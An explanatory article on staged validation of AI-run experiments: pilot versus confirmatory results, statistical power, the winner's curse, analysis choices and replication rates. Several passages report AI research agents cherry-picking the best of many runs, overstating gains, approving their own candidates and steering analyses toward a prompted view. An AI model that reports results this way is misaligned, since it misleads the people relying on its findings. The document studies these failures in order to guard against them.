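# Pilot results and established findings: staged validation for experiments run by AI

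## Pilot results, confirmed results and established findings

A pilot experiment is a small first experiment that tests whether a method works or an idea deserves a larger test. Most experimental fields rely on pilots because they lack the time and money to test every idea at full size. Readers often treat pilot results as more certain than they are. Someone copies a number from a handful of runs into a summary, someone else builds on the summary, and soon both treat the number as an established finding. Staged validation is a way to prevent this. Researchers label the result provisional and upgrade the label only when the result meets conditions they wrote down in advance, on more data, with different experimenters and under different circumstances.

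Suppose an AI research agent (a language model with tools that plans, runs and reports experiments with little human direction) is trying to improve the recipe for training a small language model. It tries 40 changes. For each one, it trains the model once with the change and once without, and scores both versions on the same benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. The model scores 3 points higher with one change, a new schedule for how fast it learns as training goes on. The agent reports that the new schedule "improves training".

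That sentence merges three questions: whether the agent settled on this hypothesis before it saw the data, how precisely it measured the 3 points, and over what range of models, data and tasks it tested the schedule. The agent did not settle on the hypothesis beforehand, measured the 3 points very roughly, and tested the schedule on one small model and one benchmark. The schedule may still be a good idea, but most people who read "improves training" will take it as a statement about training language models in general, and the agent has almost no evidence for that.

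### Before or after seeing the data

A result is exploratory if the researcher chose or changed its hypothesis, measure or analysis after seeing the data, or picked it from many attempts. The new schedule's result is exploratory because the agent picked the schedule from many attempts after seeing that it scored best. A confirmatory test uses fresh data, and the researcher fixes the hypothesis, measure, analysis and pass mark beforehand. To test the schedule, a researcher might write down, before starting any new runs, that it must beat the old one by more than 0.6 points on questions not used in the search, averaged over 16 new training runs of each.

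People who build predictive models already separate exploration from testing when they hold out some of their data. In an online statistics textbook, Lakens compares exploration to fitting a model on training data, and testing to measuring the model's errors on data that wasn't used to fit it.

"Pilot" and "exploratory" overlap but differ in meaning. "Pilot" describes the size and purpose of an experiment, while "exploratory" describes how a claim came out of it. A search for patterns in a million patient records is not a pilot, but any pattern it finds is exploratory. A pilot can also test a hypothesis fixed in advance, but with too little data to settle it. Mayer, Tuckermann and Muche (2022), in *Could a phase model help to improve translational animal research?*, separate the two for this kind of reason and divide animal research into pilot, exploration and confirmation phases.

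### How precise the measurement is

The effect size is the size of the difference, here 3 points. Chance affects it, because every training run involves random choices. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and the same recipe with a different seed gives a somewhat different score. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) compares this seed noise to the noise floor that a signal must exceed to be detected.

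Suppose the scores from repeated runs of a recipe have a standard deviation of 1 point. When we compare two recipes, the standard error is the typical distance between the measured difference and the true one. With one run of each recipe, it is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points. With 16 runs of each, it is √(1/16 + 1/16), or about 0.35 points, a quarter as large.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the change did nothing. A 3-point gain with a standard error of 1.4 gives a p-value of about 0.017. People often misread this as the probability that the schedule is useless. The calculation also assumes that the agent planned and ran only this comparison, but the agent ran 40 and reported the best.

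A false positive occurs when a useless change passes the test. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The two sizes of test compare like this, with pass marks that give a useless change the same small chance of getting through:

| | 1 run of each recipe | 16 runs of each recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 1.4 points | 0.35 points |
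| Pass mark | 2.4 points | 0.6 points |
| Chance that a useless change passes | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Power, if the true gain is 1 point | 16% | 87% |

If all 40 changes were useless, about two would still pass the small test. A change with a true gain of 1 point would usually fail, and would pass only if its measured gain were at least 2.4 points. This upward bias in selected results is called the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) models it for agents that keep whatever scores better.

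Prime Intellect used such a pass mark in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, an August 2026 experiment in which agents built on 18 AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents had to bring the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, below 3.28 in as few training steps as possible. To claim a record, an agent had to train the model with its recipe eight times, on random seeds it could not alter, and the average loss had to be below 3.27859. The small extra margin cuts the chance of passing by luck to roughly one in a thousand.

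### How far the result reaches

Reproduction means rerunning the same analysis or code on the same data to see whether the same numbers come out. Replication means repeating a study with new data to see whether the finding holds. If a colleague runs the agent's scoring script on the saved answers and gets the 3-point gap again, that is a reproduction. It would catch an arithmetic slip or an invented number, but it can't show that a lucky seed produced the gap, because the saved answers come from the same runs. If a second team trains its own models with and without the schedule, it is attempting a replication.

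Usage of "reproducibility" and "replicability" varies between fields, as AI Engineer's *Autoresearch and Automated Experimentation* notes, and some writers swap the two words or treat them as synonyms. The difference matters a good deal in computing, where rerunning code is easy and feels like checking the finding. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position*, a paper on empirical research in machine learning, that exact reproducibility may be necessary for a finding to replicate but is not sufficient.

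Even a clean replication does not settle the range of a claim, meaning the populations, models, scales, tasks and conditions it is supposed to cover. Ten teams could confirm the schedule on the same small model without anyone learning whether it helps a model a hundred times larger. Herrmann and colleagues point out that medical researchers can name the population their patients come from, but nobody has defined the population of datasets that a machine-learning benchmark samples, so it is unclear in what sense a result on some datasets carries over to others. They conclude that the field can manage only "rough" confirmation for now, which is one more reason to state the range in words instead of leaving it to a statistical test.

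### Where the distinction comes from

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot set out the difference between exploring and testing in a 1956 journal article. *Back to the Future* (Zwaan, 2014), a blog post by the editor who accepted the English translation, reports that other researchers had cited the article only twice by the time a group in Amsterdam translated it. In the translation, *The meaning of "significance" for different types of research* (De Groot, 2014), he allows researchers to use statistical tests while exploring, as long as they realise that such tests "do not have evidential impact".

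De Groot used a die to explain why. A single throw has a one in six chance of showing a six. Someone who throws ten times and reports only the best throw has an 84% chance of reporting a six, so one in six is no longer the right probability. An explorer who tries many analyses and keeps the interesting one is in the same position, except that nobody may know how many analyses were tried. De Groot's remedy was to register the hypotheses and the details of the test in advance, which psychologists now call preregistration.

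De Groot was also wary of researchers using the word "exploratory" as an excuse. A profile in The Low Countries (2024) quotes his complaint that they use it when a study they meant as a test has gone wrong. On this view, exploration is preliminary work and is close to useless unless precise hypotheses and a test follow.

Kimmelman, Mogil and Dirnagl (2014), in *Distinguishing between Exploratory and Confirmatory Preclinical Research Will Improve Translation*, argue that exploratory and confirmatory studies need different designs because they serve different purposes. They focus on preclinical research, the laboratory and animal work that precedes drug trials in people. Exploratory researchers must choose among a practically unlimited number of targets, drugs and doses, so they do best with many small, flexible experiments. Their worst mistake is to overlook something that works. A confirmatory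 study comes later and tests whether the evidence justifies the expense of a trial and the risk to patients. It needs a fixed design, a large sample and outcomes close to the ones that matter in the clinic, and the worst mistake at this stage is to let a useless drug through.

Exploratory research can be done well and still produce many false positives. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate drugs really help. A screen that catches nine in ten of those, and wrongly passes one in twenty of the rest, will return 9 good candidates and about 50 useless ones. That is a good result for a search, because it narrows 1,000 candidates to about 59, but most of those drugs don't work and the list is far from ready for patients. Kimmelman and colleagues therefore oppose applying some popular reforms to all research. They argue that larger samples in exploratory work would use more animals than the search needs,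 and that registering early ideas publicly would make it easier for rivals to take them. They want every protocol and publication to state beforehand whether the work is exploratory or confirmatory.

The argument is good, but it depends on the second stage taking place, and by their own account only a small minority of preclinical studies ever get a confirmatory test. The 2026 mid-term review of the *Stroke Action Plan for Europe 2018–2030 (SAP-E)* still describes "a huge leap from small exploratory studies to large confirmatory trials" and calls for a step in between. *Strengthening translational preclinical research through confirmatory multi-laboratory studies* proposes confirmatory animal studies across several laboratories as that step.

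Researchers who study computational methods were late to adopt the distinction. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, reviewed 115 recent articles from two biostatistics journals that tested statistical methods on simulated or real data. None described any of its research as exploratory or confirmatory, and only one stated hypotheses. In 106 articles, the methods tested included one introduced in the same article.

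Lange and colleagues hold that such a first evaluation is nearly always exploratory, for reasons that closely fit the agent and its schedule. There is no earlier evidence from which to plan a proper test. The inventors know their own method best and want it to do well. The datasets in the evaluation have often already guided the method's design, so they don't test it independently. Lange and colleagues call a finding of this kind pseudo-confirmatory when researchers present it as if it came from a test. Both they and Herrmann and colleagues describe a continuum from exploratory to confirmatory research, and a single study can have parts at either end.

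### Four evidence labels

A continuum is awkward to write on a result, so staged validation cuts it into steps. An evidence label is a tag that travels with a result and tells the reader how far anyone has tested it. Between one label and the next stands a gate, a condition that somebody wrote down in advance and that the result must meet before it may carry the stronger label. Four labels cover the ground, shown here with what each would tell a reader about the learning schedule:

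| Evidence label | What it tells the reader about the schedule |
|---|---|
| Exploratory | It won a search over 40 changes on one small model and may deserve a larger test. |
| Confirmed in the tested setting | It beat the old schedule on fresh data, on that model and kind of task, by a margin fixed beforehand. |
| Independently replicated | Another team found the gain again with new data of its own. |
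| Established for a stated range | The gain holds across the model sizes, datasets and tasks that the claim names. |

"Confirmed" means less here than it does in ordinary speech, and the words after it are part of the label. Reproduction, which checks the record of a result, has no label of its own. A result whose numbers cannot be reproduced should not carry any of the four labels.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) takes a similar approach to AI-assisted work, pairing each kind of output with a claim that the evidence justifies and one that it does not. For example, if a team of AI agents proposes a new use for an old drug and some laboratory assay results are consistent with it, researchers can claim that the idea has support under those search and assay conditions, but not that the drug is a clinically validated therapy.

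### What changes when agents run the experiments

Researchers have always selected results from many attempts, but the resources each one required used to limit the number. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let a coding agent work on the training of a small language model for two days. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent ran 700 experiments, about one every four minutes, and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied the 20 changes to a somewhat larger model, which trained 11% faster. This was a real test beyond the original setting, but it covered only one larger size and tested the changes together, so it could not show which of them made training faster.

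The low cost of running experiments matters most when the experimenter also has many free choices. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) makes this point about behavioural experiments with AI models as the subjects. Studies of human subjects also allow many choices, but recruiting people is slow and expensive, which limits how many options researchers can try. Standard machine-learning benchmarks take little time or money to rerun, but their fixed test sets narrow the choices. Experiments on AI agents have neither limit. Researchers keep rewording a prompt in response to what the model does, and at some point the pilot becomes the main study without anyone deciding that it should.

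Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment testing whether language models show anchoring, the human habit of letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. Depending on the model, the prompt, the questions and the treatment of outliers, the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that gave similar results and presented them as a robustness check.

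An AI agent that does research can make many attempts and report only the best result, and it also writes the report. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) describes systems that chain the idea, code, experiment, analysis and manuscript into a single loop, and it lists results "selected post hoc from many attempts" among the ways such a manuscript can mislead. Of the 24 working systems examined in the paper, 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Without the traces, readers cannot count the attempts behind a reported result.

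The loop also removes the step where a second person asks the first how many things they tried. The agent in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) tended to settle on the first mechanism that looked defensible, write its report after one shallow pass, and approve its own candidate. Better instructions changed where its search began but did not eliminate these problems, and the researchers eventually took the final decision away from the agent.

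When experiments are easy to run, their results are also easier to check. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of agents that estimates how much its results vary between random seeds. If a gain falls within that variation, the team trains the candidate again on a second seed before accepting it, which adds one experiment to hundreds. This is a weak filter, because a useless change can score well by chance twice and the candidate still comes from the same search, but few human laboratories could repeat every borderline result on the day they got it.

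## How much small exploratory experiments exaggerate

Testing a promising change with a second training seed makes the result more reliable, but two runs are still very few. Simple arithmetic shows how much to trust a positive result from such a small experiment.

Suppose an AI research agent tests 200 candidate changes to a training recipe, of which 20 each add 0.8 points to the benchmark score and the other 180 do nothing. For each candidate, the agent trains the model twice with the change and twice without it, using a different seed each time. This is two seeds per arm, where an arm is one side of the comparison. Scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(1/2 + 1/2), or 1 point. The agent checks only for gains, using a one-sided 5% test, which a useless change passes 5% of the time. The pass mark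 is therefore about 1.64 points.

A change that adds 0.8 points passes only if luck adds another 0.84. That happens about 20% of the time, so the power is 20% and about 4 of the 20 real improvements pass. Nine of the 180 useless changes (5%) also pass. Only 31% of the agent's 13 apparent improvements are real.

### The share of positive results that are true

The same calculation works for any batch of experiments. It needs the prior (the share of the tested ideas that really work), the power, and the error rate (the share of useless ideas that pass):

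share of positives that are true = (prior × power) / (prior × power + (1 − prior) × error rate)

For the agent's search, this is (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 0.31.

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) uses this formula to argue that most claimed findings in most fields are false. Its estimates vary widely by study type, even though the error rate is 5% throughout. If a treatment has an even chance of working, a positive result from a large, well-run randomised trial is true about 85% of the time. For a small early trial, the figure is about 25%. If researchers search 30,000 genes for the 30 that matter, almost none of their positive results will be true, however careful their methods.

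An obvious objection is that nobody knows the prior. The 10% in the example is an assumption, and in a real search the agent would have to guess. But it can try several guesses and see how much the answer moves:

| Changes that really work, out of 200 | Share of positives that are true, at 20% power | Share of positives that are true, at 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 14% |
| 10 | 17% | 46% |
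| 20 | 31% | 64% |
| 50 | 57% | 84% |
| 100 | 80% | 94% |

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, but the calculation is still useful. At 20% power, a positive result is more likely true than false only if more than about 40 of the 200 changes work. So anyone who believes a change works just because it passed is assuming that more than about one idea in five is good. They can compare that assumption with the results of earlier searches. Karpathy's agent, for instance, reported 20 useful changes in 700 attempts, or about 3%.

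Sometimes a team can measure the prior. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions, and scored every rewrite on 600 questions not used in the process. The first rewrite often helped, because the starting instruction was a single crude sentence. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the version they were meant to replace, depending on the model and task.

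Statisticians have also criticised how Ioannidis used the formula. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agree that more claims are false than many people suspect, but they call his proof partly circular because his model limits even the best studies to supplying modest evidence. Ioannidis replied in *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland* (2007) that the probability of a finding being true ranges from 0.1% to 85% in his examples, and that the equations work with any significance threshold, not just 5%.

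The threshold matters because "passed at 5%" leaves out the size of the measured gain. A measured gain of 3 points is about 8 times as likely from a change that adds 0.8 points as from a useless one. The odds that the change works were 1 to 9 before the test, so they become about 8 to 9, or a 47% chance. The same calculation for a measured gain of 1.7 points gives 24%. The 31% is an average over all the results that passed, so a reader who knows the measured gain can make a better estimate.

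These percentages have limited meaning because, as *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* explains, the model assumes that every hypothesis is either true or false. A real search turns up some changes that help a lot, some that help slightly and some that do harm, so it is often more useful to ask how far a measured gain overstates the real one.

### The exaggeration ratio

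The pass mark in the example is about twice the real gain of 0.8 points, so the winner's curse is severe. The four real improvements that pass show an average gain of 2.2 points, which is 2.75 times the real gain.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this number the exaggeration ratio: the average size of the estimates that pass, divided by the true effect. To calculate it, a researcher assumes a true effect, takes the standard error from the study, and works out what many identical studies would find. Since the true effect is unknown, they recommend trying a range of values. Here is such a range for the agent's test:

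| True gain | Power | Average measured gain when the change passes | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points | 11% | 2.1 points | 5.3 |
| 0.8 points | 20% | 2.2 points | 2.75 |
| 1.6 points | 48% | 2.4 points | 1.5 |
| 2.5 points | 80% | 2.8 points | 1.1 |

The true gain in the last row is six times the one in the first, but the measured gains differ by only a third. The measured gain in a small experiment that has passed its test is therefore a poor guide to the size of the true effect. It is no better for telling real changes from useless ones, since the nine useless changes that pass show an average gain of 2.1 points. The agent's 13 apparent improvements have an average measured gain of about 2.1 points and an average true gain of about 0.25.

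Gelman and Carlin apply the method to a study reporting that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl. The result was statistically significant, with a standard error of 3.3 points. The literature on sex ratios at birth mostly reports differences of around 1 point or less. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from a study of this size would be eight times too large on average, and would be in the wrong direction 19% of the time. If the true difference were 0.3 points, a significant result would be 25 times too large on average, and in the wrong direction roughly 40% of the time.

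The effect size assumed in a power calculation should come from outside the study, because an exaggerated estimate makes the study that produced it look adequately powered. If the agent took its average measured gain of 2.2 points as the true effect, it would conclude that its two-seed test had 71% power, when the test actually has 20%. It would then make its next experiment far too small.

Power of 20% is common. Button and colleagues estimated in 2013 that the median power of neuroscience studies was 21%. Nord, Valton and colleagues (2017), in *Power-up*, used the same data to calculate power separately for each of the 730 studies. The median was 23% overall, but 11% for studies of candidate genes, 32% for brain imaging and 50% for psychology. They conclude that low power is a serious problem in some parts of neuroscience but not in others. Dumas-Mallet, Button and colleagues (2017), in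 *Low statistical power in biomedical science*, found that about half the studies linking biological, environmental or cognitive factors to disease had power of 20% or less.

Both teams treated the pooled estimate from earlier studies as the true effect. Journals prefer significant results, so such estimates tend to be too high, as Gelman and Carlin point out, and the real power may be even lower.

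### Picking the best of many

Agents often skip the pass mark and keep whichever candidate scored best. Suppose an agent compares 16 useless changes, and each measured gain has a standard error of 2 points. The largest of 16 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best candidate will appear to gain about 3.5 points. With 4 candidates, the largest draw averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the best would appear to gain about 2 points.

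In the search over 200 changes, the top candidate will show a gain of about 3 points. It will be a real improvement a little under half the time, so it is more likely to be real than a change picked at random from the 13 that passed. But its measured gain is even further from 0.8.

Hu and Tang give a formula for how much the winner's measured gain overstates its true gain. It applies when each round uses fresh test questions:

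average overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here κ is the multiplier for the number of candidates, such as 1.77 for 16. The spread of the measured gains, σ, combines the spread of the true gains, s, with the noise in each measurement, e, so that σ² = s² + e². The fraction h² = s²/σ² is the share of the variation that is real. If all the candidates are useless, s and h² are zero, and the formula gives 2 × 1.77, the 3.5 points above. If s and e are both 2 points, the winner will appear to lead the average candidate by 5 points, and half of that lead will be real.

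The formula leaves out one error that averages to zero but can be large in any single round. Agents usually compare all their candidates with the same baseline. If the baseline scores badly by chance, every candidate looks better than it is.

Hu and Tang then tested what happens in a loop, where each winner becomes the next baseline and every round uses the same questions. They used small Qwen models, open-weight language models from Alibaba. In each round the model wrote four new versions of its instructions and scored them on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 questions. The loop kept the best version if it beat the current one, a rule called greedy acceptance. The tasks were sorting questions by type, sorting messages from bank customers, and school mathematics. Hu and Tang preregistered the study and ran each setting on eight seeds.

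The final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on the selection set than on held-out questions when the selection set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. The larger set also led to better instructions for sorting questions by type, where the smallest model's real gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points. It made no clear difference in mathematics, where no version of the loop gained more than about 3 points.

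Hu and Tang tried to fix this with three stricter acceptance rules, but none beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. One was a significance test, one discounted each gain using data from an earlier pilot, and one chose a winner on half the questions and confirmed it on the other half. With 16 questions, the pilot-based rule finished 2.1 points behind greedy acceptance and the confirmation rule 1.6 points behind, although both differences could be due to chance. The significance test did clearly worse on the task of sorting questions by type, where it missed 7 to 12 points of real improvement.

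A stricter rule adds no information, and with so few questions it rejects many good candidates along with the lucky ones. Greedy acceptance may also become stricter by itself, because later candidates must beat a baseline score that was inflated by luck. So keeping whatever scores best can be a reasonable way to search, but it is a mistake to report the winning score as the size of the improvement. When Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 questions that the loop never used, the average bias disappeared, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

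The problem also appears in GEPA, a tool already in use that improves prompts by having a language model study its own failures. With 16 validation questions and a crude starting prompt, the measured gain at sorting questions by type was 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. When GEPA started from a prompt it had already improved, the measured gain was another 25 points, but the real gain was 1.6. The exaggeration gets worse as the easy improvements run out, because the noise stays the same while the real gains shrink.

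Hu and Tang's own pilot misled them too. In their exploratory runs, loops with 16 selection questions appeared to make the models worse at sorting bank messages than at the start, but this result came from only three seeds and was not statistically significant. In the preregistered runs, the loops ended 0.6 points below the start, with a standard error of 0.7, and scores fell in four of the eight seeds.

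### Choices made during the analysis

We have assumed so far that the agent decides in advance how to analyse each comparison. If it can revise the analysis after seeing the results, useless changes pass far more often than 5% of the time.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated experiments with no real effect, and let an imaginary researcher make four ordinary choices:

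| Choice available to the researcher | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Report either of two measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 more people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or for how gender interacts with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and choose which to compare | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

"False-Positive Psychology" reports an experiment in which 20 students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track. The Beatles group was found to be nearly a year and a half younger, with a p-value of 0.040. The data were real and each step of the analysis was legitimate, but the implied effect is impossible because listening to a song cannot change a person's age.

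An agent can make similar choices, such as reporting whichever of two benchmarks improved, adding a third seed after a near miss, or excluding a run that went badly. If these choices raised its error rate to 60.7%, about 109 of the 180 useless changes would pass. Even if all 20 real improvements passed, only 16% of the positives would be true. Ioannidis's formula includes a milder form of this bias, the share of failed comparisons that researchers present as successes. If that share is 10%, the proportion of the agent's positives that are true falls from 31% to 18%.

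Running only one analysis does not prevent this problem, as Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths*. Suppose a researcher predicts that Democrats will do better on a maths problem about health care, and Republicans on one about the military. If the pattern shows up only among men, the researcher can explain that men are more ideological, and if it shows up only among women, that women may be more sensitive to context. The researcher runs one test, but would have run another if the data had come out differently. A p-value is valid only if the researcher would have run the same test whatever the data looked like, so this one is too small, even though the researcher didn't try several tests in search of a result.

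*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) documents this in AI agents. The agents received a survey dataset and were asked whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report. All were told to analyse the data rigorously, but some prompts described the agent as in favour of immigration and others as against it. The two groups got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as they chose what to try next, and diverged further when they picked a model to report. The final gap was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same survey.

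Miao and colleagues then shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare. The agents still reached opposing conclusions, with a gap about 40% as large as before. Across this and three other questions, 86% of the reports passed a review by another AI model. People with doctoral-level training in statistics checked a sample of 40 reports, and for 78% of these, a majority of reviewers found no major error. Each analysis cost about $1.68.

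Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found a weaker effect of beliefs alone than Miao and colleagues did. In nearly 5,000 runs on three datasets, telling an agent that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. But agents encouraged to hunt for support declared the hypothesis supported 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told that it was implausible. One possible reason beliefs mattered more in Miao and colleagues' study is that their agents always had 100 results to choose from, so even a mild preference could have a large effect.

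Miao and colleagues suggest measuring the problem with an "m-value", the probability that another reasonable analysis of the same data would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having agents run many analyses and log them all. In the immigration study with human analysts, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5%. The method depends on the agents trying a fair sample of reasonable analyses, which is hard to guarantee when a sentence in the prompt can change what they try.

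### Failures can be exaggerated too

A small experiment can also make a good idea look bad. Of the 20 real improvements in the agent's search, 16 fail the test, and about 4 score lower than the unchanged recipe.

In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) describe an exaggerated early result of their own. They were retraining an AI agent that uses websites by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. On a copy of the job site Indeed, the agent never clicked the filter for remote jobs because it wrongly treated the filter as already on. In an early draft, they reported 0 successes out of 14 across four retraining attempts and concluded that retraining could not fix this kind of failure.

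They then repeated one of the retraining methods five times. The agent clicked correctly on 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of test screens. Retraining usually worked but occasionally failed completely, so Sahu and Pandey withdrew the claim, which they call their most distinctive. In another experiment, they had a positive result: success rose steadily from 47% to 82% as they added training examples. When they repeated it with three fresh samples of data, the rise was no longer steady.

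With results this variable, even the direction of a difference is unreliable. Sahu and Pandey calculate that if one method is truly 7.7 percentage points better than another, comparing one run of each would favour the worse method 33% to 44% of the time.

They also looked for the source of the variation by combining three fresh batches of training data with eight seeds. The seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance. Most of the rest came from the choice of data and from differences between runs that neither the seed nor the data explained. On the hardest task, the choice of data accounted for 48%. When they drew their samples from a single batch instead of collecting fresh ones, the results appeared half as variable and the complete failures disappeared.

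An agent that varies only the seed can therefore underestimate the noise in its results. If the true standard error in the search over 200 changes were 1.5 points, but the agent set its pass mark for an error of 1 point, about 25 useless changes would pass instead of 9. The share of real improvements among the changes that passed would fall from 31% to 19%.

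## How early findings fare when they are tested again

The calculations so far predict that many positive results from small experiments are false, and that most real effects are smaller than they first appear. Researchers have tested this by repeating hundreds of published studies with new data. In psychology and the social sciences, about a third to two thirds of the findings replicated, depending on the project, and the effects were typically half their original size or less. Some projects in laboratory biology have had worse results.

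These figures are base rates, which measure how often findings of a certain kind hold up, before we consider the details of a particular one. They come from published papers, so they are only a rough guide to what an AI research agent finds in an unpublished search.

### The large replication projects

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports replications, with new participants, of 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals. Each team asked the original authors for their materials and for comments on its plan, then registered the plan publicly before collecting data. Most teams repeated the last experiment in the original paper, because the first is more often a preliminary demonstration. Of the 97 studies that had originally reported a positive result, 35 (36%) gave a statistically significant result in the same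 direction when repeated. If all 97 effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 should have done so.

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 experiments that the two journals published between 2010 and 2015. They included every experiment that met their criteria, such as using easily recruited adults and standard laboratory equipment. They usually repeated the first significant study in each paper, because if replicators always chose the last one, authors could put their safest result there. Because the original effects might be exaggerated, they planned two rounds of data collection. The first gave 90% power to detect an effect three quarters of the original size, and adding the second gave 90% power to detect one half the original size. Thirteen of the 21 findings (62%) replicated.

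The largest recent project is part of SCORE, a research programme funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals, in fields from economics to education. They drew papers at random, but time, money and expertise limited which ones they could repeat. Of 1,500 eligible papers, teams started on 198 and finished 164. About 49% of the papers replicated. The rate ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but with so few papers in each field, these differences could easily be due to chance.

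*Many Labs 2* (2018) retested 28 classic and recent psychology findings on 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. About half of the 125 groups of participants took part in each test. Fifteen of the findings (54%) replicated.

*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports an attempt to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent cancer papers. The team completed only 50, from 23 papers, partly because information was missing. The data needed to calculate effect sizes and plan sample sizes were publicly accessible for just 4 of the 193 experiments (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021, *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*). In the completed repeats, 43% of the 97 positive effects that the original papers reported as numbers were significant in the same direction. Null results replicated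 more often, with 11 of 15 null again.

A network of Brazilian laboratories repeated experiments from a broader range of papers, a random sample of life-science articles by researchers in Brazil. The experiments used three common methods: a test of cell survival, a measurement of gene activity and a maze test of anxiety in rodents. The network assigned 60 experiments to three laboratories each. The laboratories carried out 143 of the 180 planned replications, and a committee that had not seen the results rejected 53 of them, mostly because the laboratories had departed from the protocol, misjudged what counted as an independent sample, or used samples that were too small. This left 45 experiments, of which 20% gave a significant result in the original direction when the researchers combined the remaining replications. Some of these tests had low power because measurements varied more than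 planned. Among the 35 experiments with adequate power, the rate was 26%.

The table gives effects in the units each project used. A correlation, r, is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they move together perfectly. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations.

| What researchers repeated | Sample sizes, original and new | Significant in the same direction | Typical effect, original and new |
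|---|---|---|---|
| 100 studies from psychology journals (2015) | Medians of 54 and 68 | 36% | r of 0.40 and 0.20 |
| 28 psychology findings at many sites (2018) | Thousands of people in each new test | 54% | d of 0.60 and 0.15 |
| 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science* (2018) | New samples about five times as large | 62% | New effects about half as large |
| 97 positive effects from cancer papers (2021) | Medians of 8 and 12 | 43% | New effects 85% smaller |
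| 45 Brazilian biomedical experiments (2025) | Up to three new experiments for each original | 20% | Differences of 80% and 8% |
| 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences (2026) | Medians of 206 and 545 | 49% | r of 0.25 and 0.10 |

The winner's curse makes some shrinkage inevitable, because all these projects selected mostly or only positive results. The averages also mix two kinds of finding: false positives, whose effects shrink to about zero, and real effects that the original study overestimated. Camerer and colleagues tried to separate them, and estimated that 67% of the original findings were true and that the true effects were on average 71% as large as first reported. Multiplying these percentages gives 48%, which matches the overall drop to about half.

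### Why one project gives several success rates

"Significant in the same direction" is only one definition of a successful replication, and the definition matters. Suppose a second team tests the new learning schedule from the search over 40 changes. The agent had measured a gain of 3 points, with a standard error of 1.4. The second team trains the model four times with each schedule and measures a gain of 1 point, with a standard error of 0.7.

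A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of an estimate, and 95% of intervals built this way contain the true value. The agent's interval runs from 0.2 to 5.8 points, and the second team's from −0.4 to 2.4. To pool the two results, we weight each by one over its squared standard error, so the second team's result counts four times as much as the agent's. The pooled gain is (3 + 4 × 1)/5, or 1.4 points.

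The table shows the verdicts, along with what they would be if the second team had measured the same 1-point gain over 16 runs of each schedule:

| Criterion for success | 4 runs of each schedule | 16 runs of each schedule |
|---|---|---|
| The new gain is significant | Fail (needs 1.4 points) | Pass (needs 0.7 points) |
| The original gain is inside the new interval | Fail (−0.4 to 2.4) | Fail (0.3 to 1.7) |
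| The new gain is inside the original interval | Pass (0.2 to 5.8) | Pass (0.2 to 5.8) |
| The pooled gain is significant | Pass (1.4 points) | Pass (1.1 points) |

With 16 runs, it is clear that the schedule helps, but by much less than the agent reported. The verdicts still conflict because the first criterion tests for any gain, while the second tests for a gain as large as the original.

The other two criteria are too lenient here. The agent's interval is so wide that a new gain of 0.3 points would also pass, so an imprecise original result is hard to contradict. The pooled gain includes the agent's 3 points, which the agent selected as the best of 40, so the winner's curse biases the pooled gain upward.

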